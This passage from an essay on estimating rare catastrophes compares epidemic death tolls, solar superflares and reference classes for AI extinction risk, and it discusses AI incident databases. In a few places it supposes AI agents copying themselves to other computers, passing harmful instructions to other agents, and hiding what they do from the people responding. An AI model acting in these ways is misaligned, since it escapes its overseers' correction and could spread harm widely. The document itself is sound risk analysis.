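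Corral also objects that the record has gaps. Between 735 and 1485, the only epidemic in the data is the Black Death. A history of epidemics in Spain describes ten with more than 10,000 deaths that are missing from the data. Deleting epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for this, because small epidemics are missing from the record more often than large ones.

A finite mean death toll can still be enormous. Under Corral's lognormal distribution, epidemics that reach a million deaths kill 109 million people on average, about five times the average for those on record, though Corral thinks the 109 million figure is exaggerated.

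A power law with no upper limit gives some probability to death tolls larger than the world's population. Corral (2024) points out in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that the transformation moves all of that probability to just below the ceiling. This makes epidemics that kill almost everyone more likely than ones that kill somewhat fewer people, and Corral sees no physical reason for this.

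Corral showed how much the upper end of the distribution matters by keeping the same power law, starting at 200,000 deaths, and changing only how it ends near the world population of 8 billion. Some versions use an exponential taper, like the one seismologists use for the largest earthquakes.

| How the tail ends | Mean deaths per epidemic above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Taper with a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
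| Taper with a scale of 800 million deaths | 6.6 million |
| Taper with a scale of 8 billion deaths | 16.3 million |
| Sharp cut at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Everything above 8 billion moved to exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |

The transformation gives 26.5 million here instead of 20.1 million because Corral uses a simpler curve. In the bottom row, more than a third of the mean comes from a roughly 1-in-700 chance that an epidemic kills everyone. The top row is hard to reconcile with a record that includes three epidemics of more than 50 million deaths, but without it the range is still 6.6 million to 29.9 million.

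More data of the same kind would not soon show which of these curves is right. Most of them are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a sample of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk. For example, the chance of exceeding a death toll within the range of the record depends much less than the mean does on how the tail ends.

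### Letting the rate change

A record that runs from ancient Athens to the present also covers periods with very different conditions. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, dealt with this by separating the frequency of epidemics from their severity. They allowed the frequency to change over time but assumed that the distribution of severity stayed the same.

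Marani and colleagues measured severity by intensity, the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. The 1918–20 influenza killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year. Intensity has no upper limit, because an epidemic could in principle be very short, so they didn't need a ceiling. They studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had usable death tolls. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and modern treatments had ended many of them.

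A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensities over almost four orders of magnitude, with a ξ of 1.40. The number of epidemics per year, on the other hand, varied ninefold. To combine the two, Marani and colleagues calculate the chance that the worst epidemic of a year stays below intensity i:

P(worst epidemic below i) = average of F(i)^n over the years in a window

F(i) is the chance that a single epidemic stays below intensity i, and n is the number of epidemics in a given year. Under the fitted distribution, each epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of reaching the intensity of the 1918 influenza pandemic. The chance of an epidemic that intense is 0.35% in a year with one epidemic and 4.1% in a year with 12, the most in the record. The risk averaged over 20-year windows rises and falls through history.

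The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89% since 1600. The return period was 181 years at the rate of epidemics around 1918, and is 877 years at the 2000–2019 rate. A model that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years, which is too long for 1918 and far too short for today.

This flexibility leaves much less data for each estimate. If a 20-year window contains nine epidemics, Love's formula from the section on counting gives a 95% interval of 4 to 16 for the expected number, a factor of four. Longer windows would reduce this uncertainty but blur the changes the method is meant to reveal. The published interval for today's return period, 730 to 1,081 years, comes from randomly changing the recorded intensities by up to 50%, so it leaves out the uncertainty due to the small number of epidemics.

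Twenty years of data are also far too few to estimate the shape of the tail, so Marani and colleagues have to pool three and a half centuries. Their estimate for today therefore combines how often epidemics have occurred recently with how severe they were before modern medicine. Changes in monitoring also complicate the count, because an outbreak that doctors would notice today might have left no trace in 1650.

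The original version of the study became known for a different figure, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime, which it said might double in the coming decades. Both claims relied on code that contained an error. Marani and colleagues posted revised code with *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), and the journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The corrected lifetime chance is 17%, but the summary at the front of the corrected article still gives 38%.

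| Intensity of the pandemic | Return period, original | Return period, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 59 years | 129 years |
| COVID-19 without countermeasures | 209 years | 523 years |
| Influenza of 1918–20 | 400 years | 877 years |

Even the corrected lifetime figures need care, because they assume a 100-year lifetime and refer to the middle row, a pandemic in which nobody locks down or traces contacts. Marani and colleagues assume that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people under those conditions, the upper end of what detailed modelling found for some countries. For COVID-19 as it happened, the corrected return period implies a 54% chance in 100 years.

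The possible increase is based on evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because people were changing the environment. If the rate of emergence triples, the 17% rises to 44%. (In the original version, 38% rose to 76%.) The tripling is an assumption about the future based on that trend, and the fitted tail cannot confirm it.

### Simulating next year 100,000 times

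Epidemiologists know a lot about how diseases spread, but fitting a curve to death tolls uses none of that knowledge. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues instead use a catastrophe model, the kind of simulation that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

The model draws a value for each uncertain input from that input's probability distribution, starts an outbreak with those values, and follows the disease from place to place until transmission stops. The spread depends on how people travel, how vulnerable they are, what medicine is available and how well each country responds. Repeating this produces a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, each a different version of next year, with millions of outbreaks in total.

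For respiratory diseases, the simulations give an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, about 1.6 million from pandemic influenza and 0.9 million from new coronaviruses. Most years have far fewer. About half of the simulated outbreaks kill around 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million cause 68% of the deaths.

| Deaths from a respiratory pandemic | Chance per year | Chance within 25 years |
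|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 6.3% | 80% |
| 10 million or more | 4.2% | 66% |
| 25 million or more | 2.6% | 48% |
| 100 million or more | 0.6% | 14% |

Madhav and colleagues conclude that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any year, so such pandemics are not once-in-a-century events. In their results, however, a 2–3% annual chance corresponds to a pandemic that kills roughly 20 to 35 million people. They cite 6.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2022 and estimate 11 to 12 million direct deaths in 2020–21, including unreported ones. They put the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people at 4.2%, so COVID-19 may be even less exceptional than they say, depending on how many people it killed.

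The simulated tail is much thinner than the fitted ones. In the simulations, the 100-year pandemic kills 68 million people and the 1,000-year pandemic kills 220 million, about three times as many. Under a power law with Marani and colleagues' ξ of 1.40, an event ten times rarer would be 25 times as intense. Because the simulated tail is thinner, its average is finite without any special treatment of the ceiling.

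But the thinner tail comes from the model's assumptions, and there are few extreme pandemics to check them against. Madhav and colleagues say their confidence intervals cover only the randomness of drawing years from the catalogue. The model also leaves out unknown pathogens, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, so they describe their estimates as a lower bound.

A simulation lets an analyst change one part of the modeled world at a time. If a new vaccine would now arrive sooner, the analyst can shorten the delay and rerun the model, whereas someone with a fitted curve would have to wait decades for the historical record to reflect the change. This only works if the analyst knows how each part affects the outcome.

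### Running the tail out to extinction

Some researchers have extended these curves to human extinction or near-extinction. In a conference abstract from before the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, assuming a vaccine takes a year to arrive. The correction cut the estimated frequency of the most intense epidemics by more than half, so the same calculation would now give roughly 26,000 years.

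An epidemic that killed most people within a year would have an intensity of more than 500 deaths per thousand people, almost 90 times that of the 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic on record. The storm estimates were already unreliable when physicists extended them to 1.4 times the strongest storm in the modern record.

Humanity's long survival provides a rough check on the corrected curve. Extending the curve to an intensity that would kill everyone within a year gives a return period of about 35,000 years. At that constant rate, *Homo sapiens* would have had only about a 1-in-300 chance of surviving its 200,000 years. Epidemics may have been less dangerous for most of that time because people lived in small, scattered groups, but the curve provides no evidence that the risk has risen so much since.

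The death tolls collected by Cirillo and Taleb lead to even stranger results. Suppose we want to know what share of epidemics above 200,000 deaths would kill more than half of humanity. The answer depends almost entirely on the ending:

- With Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, in Corral's simplified version, about 1 in 570 would, and about 1 in 5,000 would leave nobody alive.
- With a sharp cut at 8 billion, about 1 in 1,300 would.
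- With a taper at 800 million deaths, about 1 in 700,000 would.

Corral's lognormal gives about 1 in 530, so choosing a tail that eventually falls faster than a power law doesn't solve the problem. The lognormal also implies that about 1 in 1,000 of these epidemics would kill more people than exist.

A deeper objection is that an epidemic threatening everyone would differ from historical ones in more than size. Madhav and colleagues warn that their assumptions about behaviour might fail in a massive pandemic. Governments might impose far stricter quarantines than any in the past, which would make the pandemic less deadly than the curve predicts, or society might collapse and leave the sick without care, which would make it more deadly.

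Corral also doubts that the world's population is a useful ceiling, because an outbreak does not necessarily reach a fixed share of the population. In simple models of spread, the size of the largest outbreaks can grow much more slowly than the population. The real tail might therefore start falling faster at a size far below 8 billion, but nobody has the data to say where.

Old epidemics may mislead in other ways. Smallpox was so deadly in Mexico in 1520 partly because nobody there had been exposed to it before, while Europeans had lived with it for centuries. Two large populations are unlikely to be so isolated from each other again. On the other hand, no historical epidemic came from a laboratory that set out to make a virus more dangerous, so a model that fit the historical record perfectly would still leave out that risk.

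### What carries over to AI

Death tolls vary so widely because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, one case leads to about 17 new cases in the thirtieth round of infection. If each infects 1.5 others, it leads to about 190,000. Corral shows how this could produce a power law. People ignore an epidemic while it is small and fight it once it is large, which pushes the number of new infections per case towards 1. In a simple model where that number averages exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, which has an infinite mean.

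Some AI failures could multiply in a similar way. An AI agent might copy itself to other computers, or pass harmful instructions to other agents that pass them on again. A chatbot's wrong answer to one person usually affects only that person. Analysts should treat these kinds of failure separately, because the average of past losses can be a good guide to harm that doesn't spread but a very bad one when it does.

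A ceiling on the harm makes the expected loss finite, but it doesn't determine whether the chance of reaching that ceiling is one in ten or one in a billion. For pandemics, researchers agree on the ceiling and have dozens of large events below it, yet estimates of the mean still vary more than fourfold. For an AI catastrophe, there are no events below the ceiling from which to estimate the tail of the distribution.

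COVID-19 would have killed many more people if nobody had tried to stop it, and AI incidents would do more damage if nobody shut systems down or fixed them. A count of past losses therefore measures the hazard and the response together. It will underestimate future losses if AI systems get better at hiding what they do, because people will respond later, and overestimate them if developers get better at catching failures early.

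An analyst could let the rate of AI incidents change over time, as Marani and colleagues did for epidemics. But AI changes so quickly that the time windows might have to be months long instead of 20 years, and each would contain very few serious incidents. The analyst would also have to assume that the distribution of severity stays the same as the systems become more capable, and that assumption is much harder to defend for AI than for diseases.

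Simulation can work without a long record of events, but only if the mechanism is known. Epidemiologists can measure how long a patient stays infectious and how many people fly between two cities. Security researchers may be able to make similar measurements for malicious code that spreads between computers. For a lasting loss of human control, nobody knows which quantities to measure, so a simulation would mostly reproduce its builders' assumptions.

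## Borrowing frequencies from other cases

An analyst who has neither a long record nor a known mechanism can borrow a frequency from similar cases. Life insurers can't work out a 40-year-old's chance of dying this year from that person's own past, so they use the deaths of thousands of other 40-year-olds. Kagan and Jackson used the same method when they pooled subduction zones. It replaces a long record of one thing with short records of many things, and it works only if the new case resembles the others in the ways that affect the frequency.

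### Watching 56,000 other suns

A solar flare is a sudden burst of light and other radiation from the Sun. Large flares often come with a coronal mass ejection, but either can happen without the other. The flare that Carrington saw in 1859 released about 4 to 6 × 10³² ergs of energy. A superflare of 10³⁴ ergs would release about 20 times as much, and nobody has seen one on the Sun.

People have observed solar flares for less than two centuries. Sami Solanki, quoted in the Max Planck Society's *Solar Superflares once per Century* (2024), explains that astronomers can watch thousands of similar stars for a short time instead of watching the Sun for thousands of years. The Kepler space telescope observed such stars from 2009 to 2013. In *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024) selected 56,450 of them with about the same temperature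 and brightness as the Sun. They left out stars known to rotate in less than 20 days (the Sun takes about 25), because fast rotators tend to be younger and more active. They counted a flare when a star stayed far above its usual brightness for at least two consecutive half-hour measurements, and they checked the images to confirm that the light didn't come from a neighbouring star.

They found 2,889 flares on 2,527 stars. Turning that into a rate takes two steps:

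56,450 stars × about 4 years ≈ 220,000 star-years

2,889 flares ÷ 220,000 star-years ≈ 0.013 a year, or one per star every 76 years

This count includes flares below 10³⁴ ergs. Larger flares occur at a rate of 0.00863 per star per year, or one every 116 years, which is the "once per century" in the title.

The statistical error on that rate is about 2%, because the rate is based on roughly 1,900 flares. The single Carrington storm gave an interval from almost zero to more than 20% per decade. But the 2% covers only the uncertainty in the average for these stars, and doesn't account for the possibility that the Sun is not typical of the group.

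An average can also hide large differences between the stars. If all the stars flared independently at the same rate, a Poisson model predicts that about 70 of the 2,889 flares would be repeats on a star that had already flared. The actual number was 362. Flares may come in clusters, but the counts would also fit if about one star in five produced all the flares and the rest produced none. The Sun would then have a superflare about every 20 years if it belonged to the first group and never if it belonged to the second, and "once per century" would be wrong for every star in the sample. Vasilyev and colleagues acknowledge that flaring stars may differ from the others in some way that their selection missed. About 30% of flaring stars have a known companion star, which might produce the flares or trigger them.

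### Does the Sun belong with them?

The lack of a superflare on the Sun during the 60 years of the space age is weak evidence against a rate of one per 116 years. Even at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 60 years is about 60%.

Tree rings and polar ice cover a much longer period. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) counts seven confirmed bursts of solar particles and two candidates in about 15,000 years. If the Sun flared like the Kepler stars and every superflare sent such a burst to Earth, there should have been about 130 in that time.

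One reply is that most superflares might not send out particles. The strongest particle events on record did not come from the strongest flares, and strong magnetic fields above a flare can hold back the mass ejection that would accelerate the particles. *Empirical flare energy limits for the largest historical sunspots* (Krivova, Chatzistergos and colleagues, 2026) describes a sunspot group from October 2014 that was larger than Carrington's, yet none of its most powerful flares threw out a mass ejection. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin therefore reject a one-to-one match between superflares and particle bursts, but they can't tell whether superflares occasionally cause the bursts or the two are not directly related. If particle bursts are weak evidence about superflares, the Sun's only long record can neither refute the stellar estimate nor confirm it.

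The choice of stars matters even more. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin list five studies that all used Kepler data, yet their estimates range from one superflare every 130 years to one every 6,000 years. Much of the disagreement concerns rotation. Earlier studies included only stars with a known rotation period, which astronomers measure by watching starspots rotate in and out of view. The Sun's spots are too small and short-lived for this to work well. When researchers treated the Sun as if Kepler had observed it from afar, the standard method found the right period in only about 3% of cases, so the earlier studies would probably have left out the Sun.

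Matching the stars more closely to the Sun has not settled the question. *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data, correcting each flare for differences between its star and the Sun, and got about one superflare every 30 years. At that rate, the chance of 60 quiet years would be only 14%. The paper concludes that the Sun flares far less often than the Kepler stars. It relies partly on the lack of superflares in tree rings and ice, evidence that depends on the doubtful link between flares and particles. But it also found that only 6% of 2,987 similar stars flicker less than the Sun over a few hours, so the Sun may be unusually calm in other ways.

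A solar superflare looks possible, but one every century looks unlikely if it takes both a giant sunspot group and an exceptional flare. Earlier simulations put the largest possible solar flare at about 6 × 10³³ ergs, below the superflare threshold, which might exclude the Sun from the class. Krivova and colleagues instead measured how much of a magnetically active region takes part in modern flares, and extrapolated the most extreme cases to the largest sunspot group on record, from April 1947. They estimated that a strong flare from that group would have released about 2 × 10³³ ergs, and that an extreme outlier could have just reached the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10³⁴. A flare could be larger still if neighbouring active regions combined.

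Extrapolations from the Sun's own smaller flares give very different superflare rates. Vasilyev and colleagues get one in about 240 years, whereas Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin cite an extrapolation from X-ray measurements that gives one in more than a million years. Hudson (2023), in *The greatest GOES soft X-ray flares*, also extrapolates from X-ray data, and reports some tension between the flare expected once in 10,000 years and the one inferred for the particle burst of 774. Astronomers have directly observed superflares on stars much like the Sun, but those observations leave the Sun's own rate uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

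### Every case belongs to many classes

We can class the Sun with stars of similar temperature, with slow rotators or with unusually steady stars, and superflares may have a different frequency in each class. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case to take into account.

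Narrowing the reference class leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a frequency. Herbst, Amazo-Gómez and Papaioannou (2025), in *Comparing the Sun to Sun-like stars*, began with 265 stars on which an earlier survey had found superflares and looked for those that resembled the Sun in mass, size, rotation and the balance between dark spots and bright patches. One star was left, with one recorded flare. Even that star may not qualify, because *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* reports that it is probably no more than 1.6 billion years old, about a third of the Sun's age. If we insist on matching every property, the class contains only the Sun, whose superflare frequency is what we were trying to estimate.

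Forecasters use reference classes anyway, because they often help. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* cites a 1993 argument by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than ones based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock likewise found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate, the frequency in some class, and then adjust it. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, explains that this helps because people tend to predict the future by telling stories, and most stories are too specific to be probable.

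Reference classes are most useful when many similar questions have already been settled. Someone forecasting the cost of a railway, for example, can check which past projects were the best guide to later ones. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record to check, so their discussions may turn into what critics call "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

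### The classes proposed for AI

Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people in all areas, would cause human extinction. The table gives the results for the first 50 years after such a system arrives. Each class contains several estimates, so Freitas-Groff averaged them in two ways.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
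|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Weighted average of the classes | 3.75% | 0.032% |

One entry must be a mistake. The geometric mean for AI systems so far is listed as 0.14%, but the largest estimate in that class is 0.10%, and a mean cannot exceed the largest number in it.

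The product class is the weakest match because it includes recalls of cars, drugs and meat, which are far less severe than human extinction. The class of earlier inventions seems more natural, but no invention has caused human extinction, so its estimates come almost entirely from the prior. Freitas-Groff uses a version of the Jeffreys prior that gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions that did not cause extinction. Seven broad categories of threatening invention would give about 6%, and 80 separate inventions about 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range that Freitas-Groff reports. The estimate can therefore change tenfold depending on how finely we divide inventions, such as whether we count nuclear technology as one invention or a dozen, even though that choice has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

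People also fear outcomes other than extinction. Freitas-Groff separately estimates what share of humanity's resources AGI would control after 50 years, using comparisons such as the share of land that people use and the share of the economy that governments spend. The two averages are 16% and 26%. These figures are closer to what people mean by losing control, but a share of resources is not a probability. A large share also need not be a catastrophe, since governments control a large share of many economies.

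Steinhardt uses past catastrophes as the reference class. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives about a 2% chance of such an event each year. The frequency falls roughly in proportion to the share of people killed, so an event that kills 10% should have about a 0.2% chance each year, or 5% over 25 years. At that rate, we would expect only about one such event since 1500, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve. Older records are also incomplete, and Steinhardt suspects that much of the apparent rise in catastrophes between 1850 and 1950 comes from better reporting.

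All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were far too small to qualify. Counting from 1800, no industrial disaster has killed 1% of humanity in 226 years, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such disasters at about 1.3% a year. The industrial record is therefore consistent with a rate almost as high as the one for epidemics, wars and famines combined.

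### One question, two answers

AGI could reasonably belong to either of two classes in the table. It is one of several things that people have argued could end humanity, and it would also be a more capable newcomer in a world that humans now dominate.

The first class includes bioterrorism, large asteroids, exploding stars and nuclear war. Freitas-Groff puts the yearly chance of extinction from bioterrorism at about 1 in 89,000 and the chance of an asteroid over 10 km wide at 1 in 1.5 million. The weighted average over all these threats is about 1 in 930,000 a year, or 0.0054% in 50 years. The argument for using this class is that killing everyone is very hard, whatever the cause. But an asteroid does not pursue goals or respond when people defend themselves. The bioterrorism figure, the highest in the class, also comes from extending a power law to eight billion deaths, which raises the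 same problems as it does for pandemics.

The second class covers what happened to other species when a more capable one arrived. After humans spread across the world, about half of all species of very large mammals died out. Freitas-Groff combines this with present-day extinctions and the effects of invasive mammals on island birds, and gets 6.7%. The argument for using this class is that many arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. One objection is that people design AI, whereas other species did not guide human evolution.

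The second answer is about 1,200 times the first. Even within the second class, the result depends on which species count as "more capable". If only humans do, the extinction rate for large mammals is 50%. Freitas-Groff also divides that rate by the eight living great ape species, because the other seven caused no known extinctions, and gets 6.25%. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

Averaging the classes does not remove the disagreement, because the result depends on which mean is used. The arithmetic mean of 0.0054% and 6.7% is about 3.4%, because the larger number dominates. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.19%, because it gives equal weight to equal ratios. Freitas-Groff averages odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference for numbers this small. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces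 zeros with the next smallest value.

The arithmetic mean would be correct if exactly one class gave the true probability and each weight were the probability that its class was the right one. But the weights are judgements. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight, which largely explains why the overall arithmetic mean is as high as 3.75%. The overall geometric mean is more than 100 times lower. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and the results as a starting point, which is fair given how much the results depend on the averaging method.

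The problem also arises outside AI. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### What a good class needs

The cases in a class should share a mechanism with the new case. The Kepler stars meet this condition fairly well, since magnetic fields power flares on both the stars and the Sun. Even so, the exponent that describes how flares become rarer with size is 1.97 for the stars and 1.40 for the Sun, a gap of almost two standard errors. Asteroids and exploding stars share no mechanism with AI.

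Steinhardt asks what past catastrophes had in common. Many involved something that copies itself, such as a virus, or a group that coordinates, such as an army. AI systems can be copied, and developers can train them to coordinate, so Steinhardt expects AI to raise the rate of catastrophes. This is a good reason for concern, but we can't apply the 2% figure to AI, because it is the yearly frequency of catastrophes from all causes. We would need the share of new self-copying or coordinating things that go on to cause a catastrophe. Most new viruses never cause one, and nobody has counted them. Steinhardt's own figure for AI, an extra 10% chance over 25 years of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, is a personal judgement added to the base rate.

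The details of the mechanism also matter a great deal in the biology of extinction. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans were an exception because they ate many different things and could live almost anywhere. Large mammals in Africa, which had evolved alongside humans, survived much better than those in Australia and the Americas. An AI system that needs people to make its chips and run its power stations depends on them much as an ordinary predator depends on its prey. One that could run its own supply chain would be more like the humans who arrived in Australia. The right frequency to borrow therefore depends on facts about future AI that nobody knows yet.

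A good class also has a known exposure. Kepler's is the number of stars multiplied by the number of years. For inventions, the analyst has to decide what counts as one invention and which ones seemed threatening at the time. For past catastrophes, even years may be the wrong unit. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If risk depended on the number of doublings instead of the number of years, catastrophes should have become far more common, but Steinhardt does not see this in the data.

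Finally, the analyst should define the class before looking up the outcomes. Vasilyev and colleagues tried three definitions of a Sun-like star and got rates between 0.0077 and 0.0093 a year, so their result depended little on which of the three they used. The AI classes are much more likely to be chosen with the outcomes in mind. People compare AI to the arrival of humans partly because that arrival went so badly for other animals, and anyone who lists "threatening inventions" today already knows that none of them ended the world. An analyst could reduce the bias by writing down the rules for inclusion first and asking someone else to look up the outcomes, but it would still be hard to forget how the most famous cases turned out.

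None of the classes proposed for an AI catastrophe passes all three tests. Borrowing frequencies is more promising for large AI incidents. If an AI system controls the valves of a chemical plant, an engineer can use the accident records of other plants to estimate how often a wrongly opened valve leads to an explosion, and inspectors know roughly how many plants there are. Those records can't show how often the AI will open the wrong valve, so the engineer also needs data on the AI system itself.

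## Extrapolating from small AI incidents to large ones

Thousands of AI failures have been recorded, most of them small. Seismologists use small earthquakes to help estimate how often great ones happen, because the Gutenberg–Richter law links the two frequencies. If AI incidents followed a similar law, an analyst could count the minor ones and calculate how often to expect a disaster. As with solar storms, the analyst would need a representative sample of incidents, a single scale for their size, and a rough estimate of how much AI use produced them.

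### What the databases record

Anyone can submit a report to the public AI Incident Database, and people are encouraged to do so even when they are unsure whether an event qualifies. Its editors accept or reject reports under rules that keep growing because researchers still disagree about what counts as AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about the cause and severity of incidents as unavoidable.

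The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort and rate these reports. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that the tracker's data for 10 June 2026 contained 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors caused 567 of them, and 314 were failures or limitations of the AI systems themselves. The OECD's separate monitor, which collects news articles, listed about 14,857 incidents and hazards in May 2026.

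These totals are hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Removing duplicates and general reports from the 77 matching entries left only three individual cases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year, which represented somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations, nearly all from two entries about chatbots in general.

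Measuring the size of incidents is an even bigger problem. The MIT tracker rates each incident for ten types of harm, on a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), with 0 for no recorded harm. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody can say how many times worse, and fitting a power law requires those ratios. There are also few incidents at the top of the scale. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5.

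A scale with a highest grade also hides differences among the worst events. The official scale for nuclear accidents stops at 7. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, calculated that Fukushima would need a grade between 10 and 11 for the scale to be consistent with what accidents cost.

The ratings are not very reliable either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when two experts independently rated ten incidents, their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that level of agreement is low.

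Recording losses in dollars would solve the problem of ranks, but the databases seldom do this. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American regulators. The study could not observe what the incidents cost, so when a company had disclosed nothing relevant, there was no way to tell whether it had lost nothing or left a loss undisclosed.

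### More incidents or more use

Journalists report some failures and almost none of the uses that go well, so a collection of news stories has no measure of exposure. Press attention also changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites an aviation study that found news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while accidents became rarer.

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that can raise a count of incidents: more reporting, more use, and more harm per use. Their estimates for chatbots and self-harm in the United States show how much these can differ.

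| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

Total harm probably rose much less than the sixfold increase in the database, and each conversation probably became safer. These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every other chatbot. Allowing for that uncertainty, they give 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell, and 10% to the conclusion that harm per use rose.

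*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis for advanced AI as a whole, done by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. The company combined several signs of trouble into one index: public incidents, lawsuits, banned accounts and reports of illegal content. A second index measured use by combining numbers of users and messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the first index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the second to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When any one data source was left out, the fall was between 69% and 89%.

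The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Banned accounts are not directly comparable to lawsuits, because a ban may have prevented harm, whereas in a lawsuit somebody alleges it. The analysis also covers only three years, and Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported.

They also argue that the largest losses are rising. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions.

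We should expect larger losses when there are more incidents, even if the distribution of their sizes has not changed. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, if the number of incidents grows by a factor of 3.8, the size of the largest typically does too. A few striking cases can't show whether the tail of the distribution has also become heavier.

That combination of fewer accidents and a heavier tail has happened before. Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 and found that the rate per reactor fell substantially from the 1970s. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. The losses before 1980 followed an exponential tail. The later ones followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.55, so accidents ten times as costly were only 3.5 times rarer. Fukushima caused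 about 60% of the total damage since 1946. An analyst in 1979 whose model fit the record perfectly would have had little reason to expect such a heavy tail.

### Cyber insurance as a test case

Insurers face a similar problem with cyber catastrophes, in which one event harms many organisations at once. A recent data set lists 24 of these in about 30 years, each with losses of at least $800 million. Only six happened in the past decade, which is too few to fit the tail of a loss distribution.

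Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to fill the gap with smaller events:

1. They took insurance claims from 2020–2024 and used a language model to separate one-off losses from those that shared a cause with other claims.
2. They grouped the linked claims into events and kept those with at least two victims. This left more than 150 "kittens" with losses under $1 billion, along with four catastrophes.
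3. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. Insurance payments would have been a poor measure, because they stop at the policy's limit.
4. They fitted a power law by the method of Clauset and colleagues.

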